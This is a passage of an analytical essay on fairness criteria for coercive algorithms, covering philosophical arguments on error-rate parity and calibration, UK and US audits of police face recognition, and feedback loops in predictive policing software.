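The predictor meets only one of the eleven criteria that Hedden lists, calibration. Yet it ignores the rooms, uses the one relevant fact about each person, and makes the best forecasts anyone could make. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair and that none of the ten criteria it fails is necessary for fairness. The example has the same structure as the drivers with contraband, where equal base rates also went with unequal errors, but Hedden adds a moral claim. If the predictor is *perfectly* fair, breaking these criteria is not even a small unfairness that other considerations outweigh.

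Hedden's argument is logically hard to fault, because a single counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. He admits that the rooms in his example differ from races and sexes, which shape people's lives and have a history of oppression. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò and others, which argues that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a person's score from a tool such as COMPAS is based on what similar people did. A criterion that is irrelevant to coins might still be necessary for predictions based on similar people. Calibration has critics too. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that nobody thinks an ordinary hiring process is unfairly biased merely because it is not calibrated, and asks why algorithms should be different.

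Suppose now that a guard locks up everyone whose coin will probably land heads, because heads means the person will commit a crime. He detains three innocent people in room A and four in room B. If he shoots them instead, he murders seven innocent people. In neither case does he wrong anyone because they are in room B, and objecting to the ratio of four to three would miss what is terrible about his conduct. Hedden's example doesn't show how to judge a guard who put people in room B because of their ethnicity, or who made the coins.

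### What can unequal errors reveal?

Hellman accepts that unequal errors are not unfair in themselves but thinks they are evidence of unfairness. A calibrated score is a guide to how strongly an official should believe that someone will offend, but not to what the official should do about it. She therefore considers equal predictive value a poor measure of fair treatment.

The balance between false positives and false negatives comes closer to measuring how people are treated. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one bomber, while a criminal court accepts many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. In ProPublica's COMPAS figures, this ratio was 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if the court weighed errors for black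 defendants as airport security does and errors for white defendants as criminal courts usually do.

Hellman calls this appearance misleading. If police arrested the first 100 people they met, a court that applied Blackstone's standard perfectly would still acquit nearly all of them, and its ratio of errors would have little to do with ten to one, because the ratio depends on who comes before the court as well as how the court weighs its mistakes. But a large difference between groups still gives officials reason for caution, because the data may be wrong. Justice Brennan suspected this in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), when Oklahoma defended a higher drinking age for men with statistics on drunk-driving arrests. He suggested that police arrested reckless young men and chivalrously drove the women home.

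A decision may also *compound* an earlier injustice, even if the data are right. Hellman imagines a parole board that knows that victims of child abuse reoffend more often. If the board keeps a prisoner in jail for that reason, it adds to the harm that someone else did to him. Hellman argues that the board therefore has a moral reason to hesitate, but not that it must always ignore the fact.

Both reasons are useful to a court, which can check old records and release people, but they are harder to act on in war. Suppose an army's classifier treats frequent changes of address as a sign of membership in an armed group, and many families are moving after the army destroyed their homes. The classifier would then make those families more likely to be attacked because they had already lost their homes. An unequal error ratio might reveal the problem, but only after people had died and someone had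 established who they were.

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that predictions themselves can be open to moral criticism when a model performs unequally for systematically disadvantaged groups, whatever the later effects. In his summary of the paper, Lazar explains that Hedden's coins are not a counterexample because chance fully accounts for the difference between the rooms. By contrast, exam-monitoring software works worse for students with darker skin partly because camera makers took lighter skin as the norm. Lazar adds that a powerful body such as a state does a greater injustice by endorsing an unjust model than an individual would.

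This view lets critics object to a face recognition system before police use it to arrest anyone, and to a targeting system before the first attack. It is less convincing as an account of how badly the state has wronged a particular person. Someone jailed for a month because of a mistaken match has a much larger grievance than the unjust prediction, and if a mistaken match gets someone killed, the prediction is a very small part of the wrong.

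The cause of the gap matters on all four accounts. Long and Hedden would look for the injustice in the threshold, the data or society. Hellman would use the gap to find that injustice, and Lazar and Stone would call the model itself unjust. They would recommend many of the same investigations, but they would disagree about a gap that persists after the police have corrected their data and set one threshold for everyone, if it stems from an old injustice that nobody in the police committed.

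### Equal error rates as the best deterrent

A very different defence of parity comes from economics. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, let people decide whether to commit a crime, as Penn and Patty do. A crime brings a reward R, and staying honest brings W, such as the wage from a legal job. Someone whom the court finds guilty pays a penalty K, whether or not they did it. Each person knows their own R, W and K, and these may run higher in one group than in another. A person commits the crime if

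R − K × TPR ≥ W − K × FPR

which rearranges to

TPR − FPR ≤ (R − W) / K

Here a flag is a guilty verdict, and deterrence depends only on the difference between the conviction rates of offenders and innocent people. Punishing innocent people weakens deterrence, because those who expect punishment anyway have less to lose by offending. If a lax standard of evidence convicts 90% of offenders and 50% of innocent people, the difference is 40 percentage points. A stricter standard that convicts 80% and 20% has a difference of 60 points, and a very strict one that convicts 50% and 5% has a difference of 45, so the middle standard deters most.

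The court sees a noisy signal about each person, such as a witness statement, and commits in advance to a rule for using it. The key assumption is that the signal depends only on what the person did, so an innocent person is equally likely to look guilty in either group. Whatever the wages and temptations in each group, the court minimizes crime by making TPR − FPR as large as possible, and the same standard of evidence achieves this in both groups. In this model, the two groups therefore have equal false positive and true positive rates, even though the court aims only to minimize crime.

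A single threshold on the *probability* of guilt, which Corbett-Davies and Goel favour, does worse here. Suppose a court convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. For a group with a 10% crime rate, it needs evidence that is nine times as likely to come from an offender as from an innocent person. For a group with a 20% crime rate, four times as likely is enough. Innocent people in the second group can therefore be convicted on weaker evidence because other members of their group commit more crime. They cannot change that, so the added risk of conviction gives them no reason to stay honest.

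Jung and colleagues show that a court minimizes crime by equalizing error rates across groups if three conditions hold: people respond rationally to the rule, the court observes signals at the same rate in each group, and the signals depend on conduct and not on group. They concede that the last two rarely hold exactly. In an extension where police inspect one group more than another, the crime-minimizing court still equalizes error rates, but only among the people inspected. If it convicts 5% of the innocent people whom the police inspect, and the police inspect 10% of one group and 2% of the other, an innocent person's overall risk of conviction is 0.5% in the first group and 0.1% in the second, a fivefold disparity despite equal error rates in court. If the signals themselves are noisier for one group, as with a camera that recognizes some faces poorly, equal error rates may no longer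 minimize crime. In such cases, they suggest addressing the faulty signals before imposing a fairness constraint on the classifier.

The model also gives no weight to the suffering of people wrongly punished, so it supports equal error rates only for an institution whose sole aim is to reduce crime. Its best rule is to convict whenever the evidence is even slightly more likely to come from an offender than from an innocent person. In a group with a 10% crime rate, that means convicting some people who are almost 90% likely to be innocent. A court that also counted the harm of wrongful punishment would have to consider how many innocent people each group contains, and its best error rates would then generally differ between groups.

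Jung and colleagues note that the same deterrence model could describe lending or hiring. It applies wherever people can choose whether to acquire the property that the classifier looks for. Drivers can choose not to carry a knife, but they can't choose their nationality or take themselves off a watchlist. The model also applies, to some extent, to killing. If an army is almost as likely to kill a civilian in an area as a fighter, TPR − FPR is close to zero, and staying a civilian is hardly safer than fighting. The army therefore has a selfish reason to avoid wrongful attacks in every group, though people who fight out of conviction may not respond to the difference in risk.

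### May police profile a group?

Unlike the economists' court, which observes each person's conduct, if imperfectly, profiling uses group membership as evidence. In 2004, Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser published a qualified defence of it. They argued that extra stops may be justified if members of a group commit certain crimes at a higher rate and stopping them more often reduces those crimes. They thought that much of the hurt profiling causes comes from racism elsewhere in society and would remain if the police gave up profiling. Long reports that, on their view, benefits to other people can help justify a separate threshold for a group only if those people belong to the same group. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) cites them for the related point that more police may benefit minority residents by reducing crime.

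Annabelle Lever replied in 2005 that profiling makes the surrounding racism worse, since it adds official and public suspicion to private prejudice. Adam Hosein argued in 2018 that profiling can give the people targeted reason to feel that the state regards them as inferior citizens. These replies weaken the claim that profiling does little harm of its own. An algorithm that never uses race may do the same harm, because someone whom officers stop every month usually can't tell which variables it uses.

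The defence based on group benefits has a more basic problem. The legal scholar Aziz Huq proposes to judge a criminal justice algorithm by whether it harms a minority as a whole, including victims of crime, more than it benefits them. Hellman answers with the example of an exam that wrongly gives many well-prepared men low grades. Less prepared men who did not take the exam now face weaker competition for jobs, but their gain does not make the exam fair to the men who took it. Her example is persuasive about fairness between the people scored. Benefits to others may still matter to whether the police may use a system at all, and Hellman grants that they have moral weight.

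In *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, Duncan Purves argues that the focus on racial bias has drawn attention away from how society distributes the benefits and burdens of policing and whether people consent to that distribution. A neighbourhood that asks for more patrols after a series of shootings is in a different position from one that has patrols imposed on it, even if the stops and errors are identical. Consent is hard to establish, though, because the residents who ask for patrols at public meetings are often older than the young men whom the officers will stop.

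For detention, the group defence depends on evidence that jailing some members makes the others safer by enough to outweigh the harm to families and neighbours. The defence is much weaker for military attacks. When an army kills civilians by mistake on enemy territory, the gain in security usually goes to the army's own population. The civilians' neighbours mostly face more danger, and no one has asked for their consent.

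*Evidence Without Injustice* compares two systems that direct police patrols, one using historical crime records and the other using cameras that detect offences in progress. Both may send more officers to minority districts, and the paper argues that existing theories of fairness cannot fully explain why the two seem morally different. It proposes asking whether the evidence would still be good in a society without the relevant injustice. Footage of a robbery would still be good evidence, but a long record of arrests in one district might not be. The test is attractive because it does not excuse the robber, but it requires officials to estimate crime in a society that has never existed.

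### Can people avoid being mistaken for a threat?

Many people think that statistical prediction violates a right to be treated as an individual. Renée Jorgensen offers a more practical test by interpreting this right as a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. On this reading, the state may use statistics, but citizens must be able to anticipate which variables count against them and avoid those variables through their own choices. The state may not treat unchosen traits or marks of unjust disadvantage as evidence of crime.

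Under this test, a court may count a missed hearing against a defendant, because he could have attended it, but not his age or the poverty of his district. Two courts could have the same false positive rates, but if one used missed hearings and the other used district poverty, only the first would give innocent people a way to stay out of jail. Excluding age makes predictions less accurate, since age is among the strongest predictors of crime. A secret list of variables also fails the test, but publishing the list helps offenders evade detection.

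She considered people who kill because they sincerely but mistakenly believe that someone is attacking them in earlier work on defensive force, published in 2017 under the name Renée Jorgensen Bolinger. A rule that excuses such mistakes has to balance the defender's safety against everyone else's claim to live without fear of being killed by mistake. If defenders read the same gesture as more threatening when a black man makes it, a rule that excuses every understandable error protects black people less than others. Neither a sincere belief nor an accurate crime statistic removes that disadvantage. It is fairer to excuse defenders who respond to acts that anyone can easily avoid, such as pointing a gun.

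The difference between detention and death matters more in Jorgensen's argument than in Long's. A person wrongly detained may learn what misled the police and change their habits, but a civilian in a war zone may be killed the first time they are misidentified. Civilians also often cannot reasonably avoid the behaviour that makes them look like a threat. Men of fighting age cannot change their age or sex, and a farmer who has to work at night cannot easily stop. For killing, Jorgensen's approach would therefore rule out many predictors, even if they were accurate and caused equal errors in every group.

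### What if the state has no right to use the power?

Every argument so far assumes that the state may act against the people it correctly identifies. Long doubts this about pretrial detention, his main example. He grants for the sake of argument that it is sometimes justified, but thinks the fairest course is often to abolish a procedure, plausibly including most pretrial detention. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, objects to the whole debate about making algorithms fair. In his view, an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, so critics should examine the organization that uses it and the politics around it.

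South Africa's pass laws, in force until 1986, show that a classifier can have good statistics and still serve injustice. The laws required black people to carry documents that controlled where they could live and work. A perfect classifier would have identified everyone in breach and nobody else. Its false positive rate would have been zero for every group and its scores perfectly calibrated, but it would have made the laws more oppressive by making them harder to evade. The fairness criteria treat every true positive as a success, but it is a success only if the property detected justifies the burden imposed on the person.

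Unequal error rates can matter even under an illegitimate power. Suppose two secret police forces each jail a thousand innocent people, one picking them at random and the other picking only members of a religious minority. Both forces wrong every prisoner, but the second also degrades the minority, so its prisoners have a complaint that the others lack. Hellman distinguishes complaints about how the state treats someone compared with others from complaints that it fails to treat them as it should, and a person can have both. Equal treatment would answer only the comparative complaint. The second force could equalize treatment by jailing more people from the majority, a form of the levelling-down problem that also affects parity criteria in legitimate institutions.

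Philosophers of war disagree about the same question. Jeff McMahan argues that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause generally do wrong even when they kill enemy soldiers. If he is right, an aggressor's targeting system causes wrongful deaths even when it works as intended, and greater accuracy may only help the aggressor to win. The law of war deliberately binds both sides to the same rules, whether or not their cause is just, so an invading army owes civilians the same care as the defenders do, even if it had no right to invade.

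## What have audits of police face recognition found?

Police face recognition is one of the few coercive uses of a classifier that outsiders have tested on volunteers. The testers know who the volunteers are, so they can count missed matches as well as wrong ones. The software scores how similar two faces are and treats a score above a set threshold as a possible match. Who is harmed by a wrong match depends on how the police use the software.

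### Stored searches and live scans

In a *stored search*, which British police call retrospective facial recognition, an officer submits a photograph of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's security camera, and software looks for similar faces in a database. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Britain's Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they arrest. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, explains that an operator checks the possible matches before passing them to investigators.

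In a *live scan*, cameras on a van or a fixed post compare everyone who walks past with a watchlist, which may include missing people as well as suspects. After an alert, an officer on the street decides whether to act. Without a match, the system deletes the person's facial data at once, according to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. POST counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using live scans in March 2026.

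A wrong match in a live scan harms the passer-by. Wilding and Boffey report that police in London held Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, for 30 minutes after one such match. In a stored search, a wrong match harms the person whose picture is in the database. It does no harm to the unknown person in the photograph, and if he committed the crime it helps him, because the police go after someone else. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth describe a man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after a stored search confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

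This makes the false positive rate harder to interpret. For stored searches, testers define it as the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return somebody. A rate of 5% for Black people therefore means that 5% of searches for Black people who are not in the database return somebody else. Most of the people wrongly returned are also Black, because the software confuses people who look alike, but the two groups do not match exactly. The rate also does not account for how often police search. People can avoid a street with a camera van, but anyone in the database can be wrongly returned by any search that police run against it.

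### Errors in the Police National Database

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the database's software, made by Cognitec, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and built a reference database of about 180,000 images, mostly real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the reference database and 3,914 for people who were not.

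Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it also returns candidates when the right person is not in the database, so police who want to avoid wrong matches need a threshold.

| Group searched for | False positive rate at 0.7 | False positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.9 | True positive rate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0% | 90.5% |
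| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 92.1% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 96.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 90.1% |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. There is clearly a gap, but its exact size is uncertain because the figure for white people probably comes from a single volunteer.

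Ratios are a bad guide to how much harm these errors do. Judging fairness by the ratio would favor a threshold of 0.7 over 0.8, even though 0.7 produces far more mistakes. At 0.8, the error rate for Black women is about a hundred times the rate for white women, which amounts to about 10 extra wrong results per hundred searches. At 0.7, the rate is only about five times as high, but there are about 57 extra wrong results per hundred searches.

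At a threshold of 0.9, the false positive rates are all zero, but the true positive rates differ. The software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people, and these differences are statistically significant. If these differences held in practice, crimes by Black suspects would go unsolved more often, which would harm the victims of those crimes.

Finding no errors in 3,914 searches is also limited reassurance, because that result is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 1,300, and the national database is roughly a hundred times larger than the one in the test. In its work on live scans, the laboratory assumes that the false positive rate grows in proportion to the number of reference images, as long as the rate is small. On that assumption, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would become about 8%, and the 0.2% that the laboratory measured at 0.85 would become almost 20%.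 The volunteers' photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many stills from security cameras. However, the test left out the operators who check the candidates, and they presumably reject many of the wrong ones.

Unequal false positive rates are common in other companies' software too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to a hundred. Some algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter. Even very accurate systems can have this disparity. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites research, covered by the Federation of American Scientists, which found that the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women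 over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Comparing the worst group with the best among many will always look dramatic, and the ratio is little guide to how often either group is misidentified. If the men's rate were one in ten million, the women's would be about one in 28,000.

### Whose photographs do police submit?

The rates in the table treat all groups as equally likely to be searched for, but police submit many more photographs of men than of women. The laboratory therefore calculated who would be the top candidate in searches with no true match, first with equal numbers of photographs from each group and then with numbers proportional to each group's arrests in England and Wales.

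| Photographs submitted | Threshold | Searches returning anyone | White men | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | None | 100% | 13% | 15% | 20% |
| As in arrests | None | 100% | 47% | 10% | 4% |
| Equal numbers | 0.7 | 34% | 4% | 12% | 37% |
| As in arrests | 0.7 | 13% | 29% | 16% | 9% |

*The last three columns give each group's share of the wrong top candidates. Asian people and white women make up the rest.*

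With no threshold, an unbiased algorithm and equal numbers of submitted photographs would give each of the six groups about 17% of the wrong top candidates. The software's bias lowers white men's share to 13%, and submitting photographs in proportion to arrests then raises it to 47%. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that whose photographs police submit can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

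That is true, but the algorithm matters much more once there is a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women account for 1% of the arrests in this calculation but 9% of the wrong top candidates, while white men account for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong candidates. Arrests are also not a neutral baseline, because a force that arrests too many Black men will also have too many of their pictures in its database.

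The table also shows that making shares of errors more equal can conflict with reducing the number of errors. In 100 searches with no true match, with photographs as in arrests, the software puts a Black person first in 14 searches without a threshold and in about three with a threshold of 0.7. The threshold raises Black people's share of the errors from 14% to 25%, but cuts the number of errors that affect them by more than three quarters. Innocent Black people in the database would probably want to keep the threshold, even though it makes the shares less equal.

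### Police chiefs raise the threshold and lower it again

According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their face recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the order because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

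The forces' complaint should be taken seriously, since a missed match can leave a rapist free. But the two percentages are shares of searches that returned a possible match, right or wrong, so they don't show how many real leads the police lost. Suppose the true positive rates from the laboratory's test applied, so that 92% of true matches survived a threshold of 0.9, and suppose every result at this higher threshold was correct. Then about 15% of searches had a true match to find. At the lower threshold, about 41 of the 56 searches per hundred that returned anyone would have returned only the wrong people.

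The real figure could be much lower. On blurred images, a high threshold would discard many more true matches than it did in the test, and this may be what the forces saw. They could have checked by following up a sample of the lost matches. The Home Office (the interior ministry) and the Council have refused to say which threshold police now use, so outsiders cannot tell which of the laboratory's results apply.

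The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia, and says that tests found no statistically significant bias in it.

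The reversal is the clearest case of a fairness measure changing what police did, if only for a month. Hardt's lender could measure its loss from equal error rates in profit, whereas the police measured theirs in "investigative leads", some of which point to innocent people. A force that judges success by the number of possible matches will always see a stricter threshold as a loss, even when most of the matches it loses are wrong.

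### Two tests of the Essex cameras

Essex Police began regular live scans in August 2024, with software from Corsight. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports the campaign group Big Brother Watch's criticism that the force at first justified its threshold with test results for a different company's algorithm. Essex Police then commissioned two studies of its own system, one from the University of Cambridge and one from the National Physical Laboratory.

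The Cambridge researchers put 188 paid actors on a watchlist or in the crowd during real deployments in Chelmsford. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software on video from five deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, in which 401 volunteers walked past the cameras about ten times each.

| At threshold 55 | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
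|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 401 |
| Setting | Live, from police vans | Recorded video |
| True positive rate | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black compared with white participants | 31% more likely to be identified | 90.8% against 87.6% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes | No |

The Cambridge comparison comes from *Algorithm bias halts Essex Police facial recognition trial* (2026), which also reports that the system was 14% more likely to identify men than women.

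The studies' seemingly contradictory results look much more alike when one compares misses. If the Cambridge percentages compare simple rates, and a quarter of the participants were Black, the cameras there missed about 40% of Black participants and 54% of white ones. In the laboratory's test, the figures were 9% and 12%. In both cases, the system missed Black participants about a quarter less often than white ones. When a system finds nearly everybody, no group can be 31% more likely to be found than another, so a large gap in the street can become a small one under good conditions. The laboratory's result is therefore weak evidence against the Cambridge gap, though this doesn't prove that the gap is real.

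The laboratory ran its test in good conditions. The days were sunny, the volunteers had been told not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera, and the watchlist photographs were taken the same day. Even so, the true positive rate ranged from 84% to 93% between deployments, a wider range than between ethnic groups. More Black volunteers took part on the day with the highest rate, so the place and the weather may explain some of the small difference between groups.

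A wanted man who passes the Chelmsford cameras is therefore more likely to be caught if he is Black. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge authors, told Wilding and Booth that this warrants further investigation. A wanted Black man could complain of selective enforcement, but a higher true positive rate helps a missing child on the same watchlist, who needs to be found. A single true positive rate for each group combines these cases. Essex Police does not normally record the ethnicity of the people on its watchlists, so it cannot say how many people in each group the gap affects, or whether it helps or harms them.

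### Few false alerts, from very few people

Both studies found that the Essex system rarely flagged people who were not on the watchlist. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory expects one false alert per 5,700 passers-by with a watchlist of 18,000 images, and one per 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800. The second rate would produce about 18 false alerts per million passers-by, compared with 1,000 from the hypothetical camera that was right in 0.9% of its alerts.

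It is less clear whether these alerts fall equally on all groups. In the Cambridge study, four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the participants. The study describes this as unlikely to be due to chance alone. If each misidentified person had a one-in-four chance of being Black, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Three or more would be Black 17% of the time, so with one fewer Black person among the six, chance would have been a plausible explanation.

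The laboratory's evidence is even thinner. At threshold 55, against 180,000 images, it recorded seven false alerts from three people, two of them Black and one Asian. The published rates imply that five of the seven came from one Black woman, whom the system flagged on half of her ten walks. Three people are too few for a significance test to detect a difference between groups. The average rate of one in 5,700 also hides how much the risk can vary between individuals. Someone who happens to resemble a person on the list can trigger an alert on half of their trips past the cameras.

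At threshold 50, ten people triggered 21 false alerts, and the difference between ethnic groups became significant. Black participants had a false positive rate of 1.7%, while white participants had no false positives. The laboratory called the system inequitable at this threshold with a list of 18,000 images, because it expected one false alert for every 375 Black women who passed. It called the same system equitable with a list of 1,800 images, because the expected rate fell to about one in 3,700, which meets police guidance on false alerts. The ratio between the groups is the same in both cases, so the laboratory's judgement depended on how many people would be wrongly flagged rather than on whether the groups' rates matched.

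By contrast, the system was judged fair at threshold 55 because the test found no statistically significant difference. This is a poor definition of fairness, because a test with fewer volunteers would be more likely to find the system fair. It would be more informative to report the largest gap that the data cannot rule out.

According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the force paused its deployments after the Cambridge findings, asked its supplier to improve the software, and consulted the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. He advised against going below 50 without exceptional need and against going above 55, because the force would then miss offenders. The force chose 55. It resumed deployments in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

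The choice of 55 is defensible, but Essex Police's claim that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications is not. The Cambridge study's remark about the four Black participants is such evidence, though weak.

Results since then are encouraging. Corsight reports 353,000 faces scanned and 57 arrests without a false match, whereas the laboratory's estimate would imply about six false alerts even with a watchlist of 1,800. The software may have improved, or the estimate, which depends on three people, may have been too high. London's Metropolitan Police reported one false alert among almost half a million faces in a trial in Croydon, though Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force has not released the full evaluation. Such figures can show that false alerts are rare, but not the true positive rate, because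 nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. They also include too few false alerts to compare between groups.

### Who ends up in front of the camera?

Some forces also let officers choose a person to photograph with a smartphone and compare the picture with custody photographs. South Wales Police officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children this way in 2025, according to figures that Big Brother Watch obtained from the force, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026). Ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people scanned, compared with 7% of the population and 11% of arrests.

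A minority resident was therefore about four times as likely to be scanned as a white resident. Even if the software had the same error rates for everyone, minority residents would face about four times as many wrong matches per head. To equalize wrong matches, the software's error rate would have to be about a quarter as high for minority faces as for white faces, and minority residents would still be scanned more often. No test of the algorithm could detect this problem, because it arises before the algorithm processes a face.

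The figures do not prove that officers discriminated. More than half of the scans involved someone suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. The right comparison is with people in those situations, and nobody has counted them. Arrest figures are a better comparison than population figures, but they also depend on whom officers choose to arrest. The force said that the data raise "concerns about disproportionality" and that it is reviewing its approach.

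Live scans involve a similar choice. A van parked in one neighbourhood every week scans the same residents repeatedly, but an audit's error rate per face scanned does not show how often each person was scanned.

### From a possible match to an arrest

The Home Office's main answer to findings of bias is that trained officers review every result. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on how well this review works for stored searches. UK police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. According to a summary by CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition, inspectors found that officers sometimes relied on a possible match without enough checks. They also found that forces did not always record their use of the software and had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

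The missing records matter for the fairness criteria because police cannot calculate even the precision of their searches if nobody records why someone became a suspect. Without that information, the 74% could be mostly good leads or mostly bad ones. Photographs kept too long add to the harm directly by exposing people to searches that should not have included them.

The data regulator's audits of five forces reached similar conclusions, finding inconsistent compliance with data protection law. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that searches of stored images did worse than live scans. The evidence of unequal errors and weak checks is also stronger for searches of stored images, although public debate has focused on the vans used for live scans. The Home Office announced *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition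 technology* (2026) in the same month as the inspectorate's report.

American cases show how a human check can fail. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurred still from the shop's camera with his driving licence photograph. Police showed his picture, among others, to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. Most of the other Americans known to have been wrongly arrested after a face match are also Black, but calculating error rates would require knowing how many searches police ran for each group.

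The contractor's choice was hardly independent of the software's match. The software had searched millions of photographs for someone who looked like the thief, so a person comparing the same faces was likely to make the same mistake. Evidence of where Williams had been on the day of the theft would have been an independent check. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone on the basis of a face match alone, or of a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

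## Can crime prediction be tested against police records?

The National Physical Laboratory could count the mistakes of face recognition software because it knew who its volunteers were. Crime prediction software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them, and testers cannot arrange crimes to check those forecasts. They instead compare the forecasts with police records, which contain only the crimes that victims reported or officers discovered.

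### A score can fit the arrests and miss the crime

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, half have a 40% chance of committing an offence within a year and the other half have a 20% chance. Police patrol one group's streets twice as heavily, so they arrest 60% of its offenders and 30% of the other group's. Software trained on past arrests then accurately scores each person's chance of arrest.

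| Score | Group | People | Arrested | Offended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | Heavily policed | 500 | 120 | 200 |
| 12% | Heavily policed | 500 | 60 | 100 |
| 12% | Lightly policed | 500 | 60 | 200 |
| 6% | Lightly policed | 500 | 30 | 100 |

The score is perfectly calibrated to arrests, because in both groups police arrest 12% of the people who score 12%. But among people with that score, members of the lightly policed group are twice as likely to have offended as members of the heavily policed group. If police visit everyone who scores at least 10%, they visit all of the heavily policed group but only half of the lightly policed group. An auditor who had only arrest records would find no problem, because the scores and the records contain the same error.

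Police records also distort error rates. In the lightly policed group, police visit 440 people they never arrest. An auditor would count all of them as false positives, although 140 did offend.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem *label bias* and see no easy solution. Developers often predict arrests for violent crime instead, because they believe these arrests depend less on whom the police choose to watch. That may work for a court's risk score, but it doesn't help a police force that wants to know where people sell drugs.

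### How patrols create their own evidence

The best-known demonstration is *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that did not depend on the police. The estimate combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but two areas with mostly poor and non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

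Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a company whose software marked small squares on a map for patrol. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, so it satisfies anti-classification. It would still have sent police to black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, though the two groups used drugs about equally often. When the researchers assumed that officers record 20% more crime wherever the software sends them, its forecasts concentrated more and more on the same squares.

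The comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, a weakness Lum acknowledges in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). Street dealing may be much more concentrated than drug use, but it would have to be extremely concentrated to explain a 200-fold gap.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that such a loop can start from a small difference in crime rates between districts. In a simplified version of their model, officers find a crime on 10% of patrols in district A and 11% of patrols in district B. The police make 1,000 patrols a month and divide them between the two districts according to the previous month's records.

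- In the first month, each district gets 500 patrols. Officers record 50 crimes in A and 55 in B.
- In the second month, B therefore gets 524 patrols and A gets 476. Officers record about 58 crimes in B and 48 in A.
- By the eleventh month, B gets 72% of the patrols, and by the fiftieth it gets 99%.

B's fair share would be 52%. Every record is accurate, but the police compare the counts without allowing for the number of patrols that produced them. In the full model, which also keeps old records, all patrols end up in B as well. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the final split is random and depends on the initial records, so the district that police used to watch more will probably keep getting more patrols.

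Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If officers go to district A on 90% of days, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in B. In simulations with the Oakland data, the correction brought PredPol's forecasts close to the true split, although they remained noisy.

### Victims' reports are uneven too

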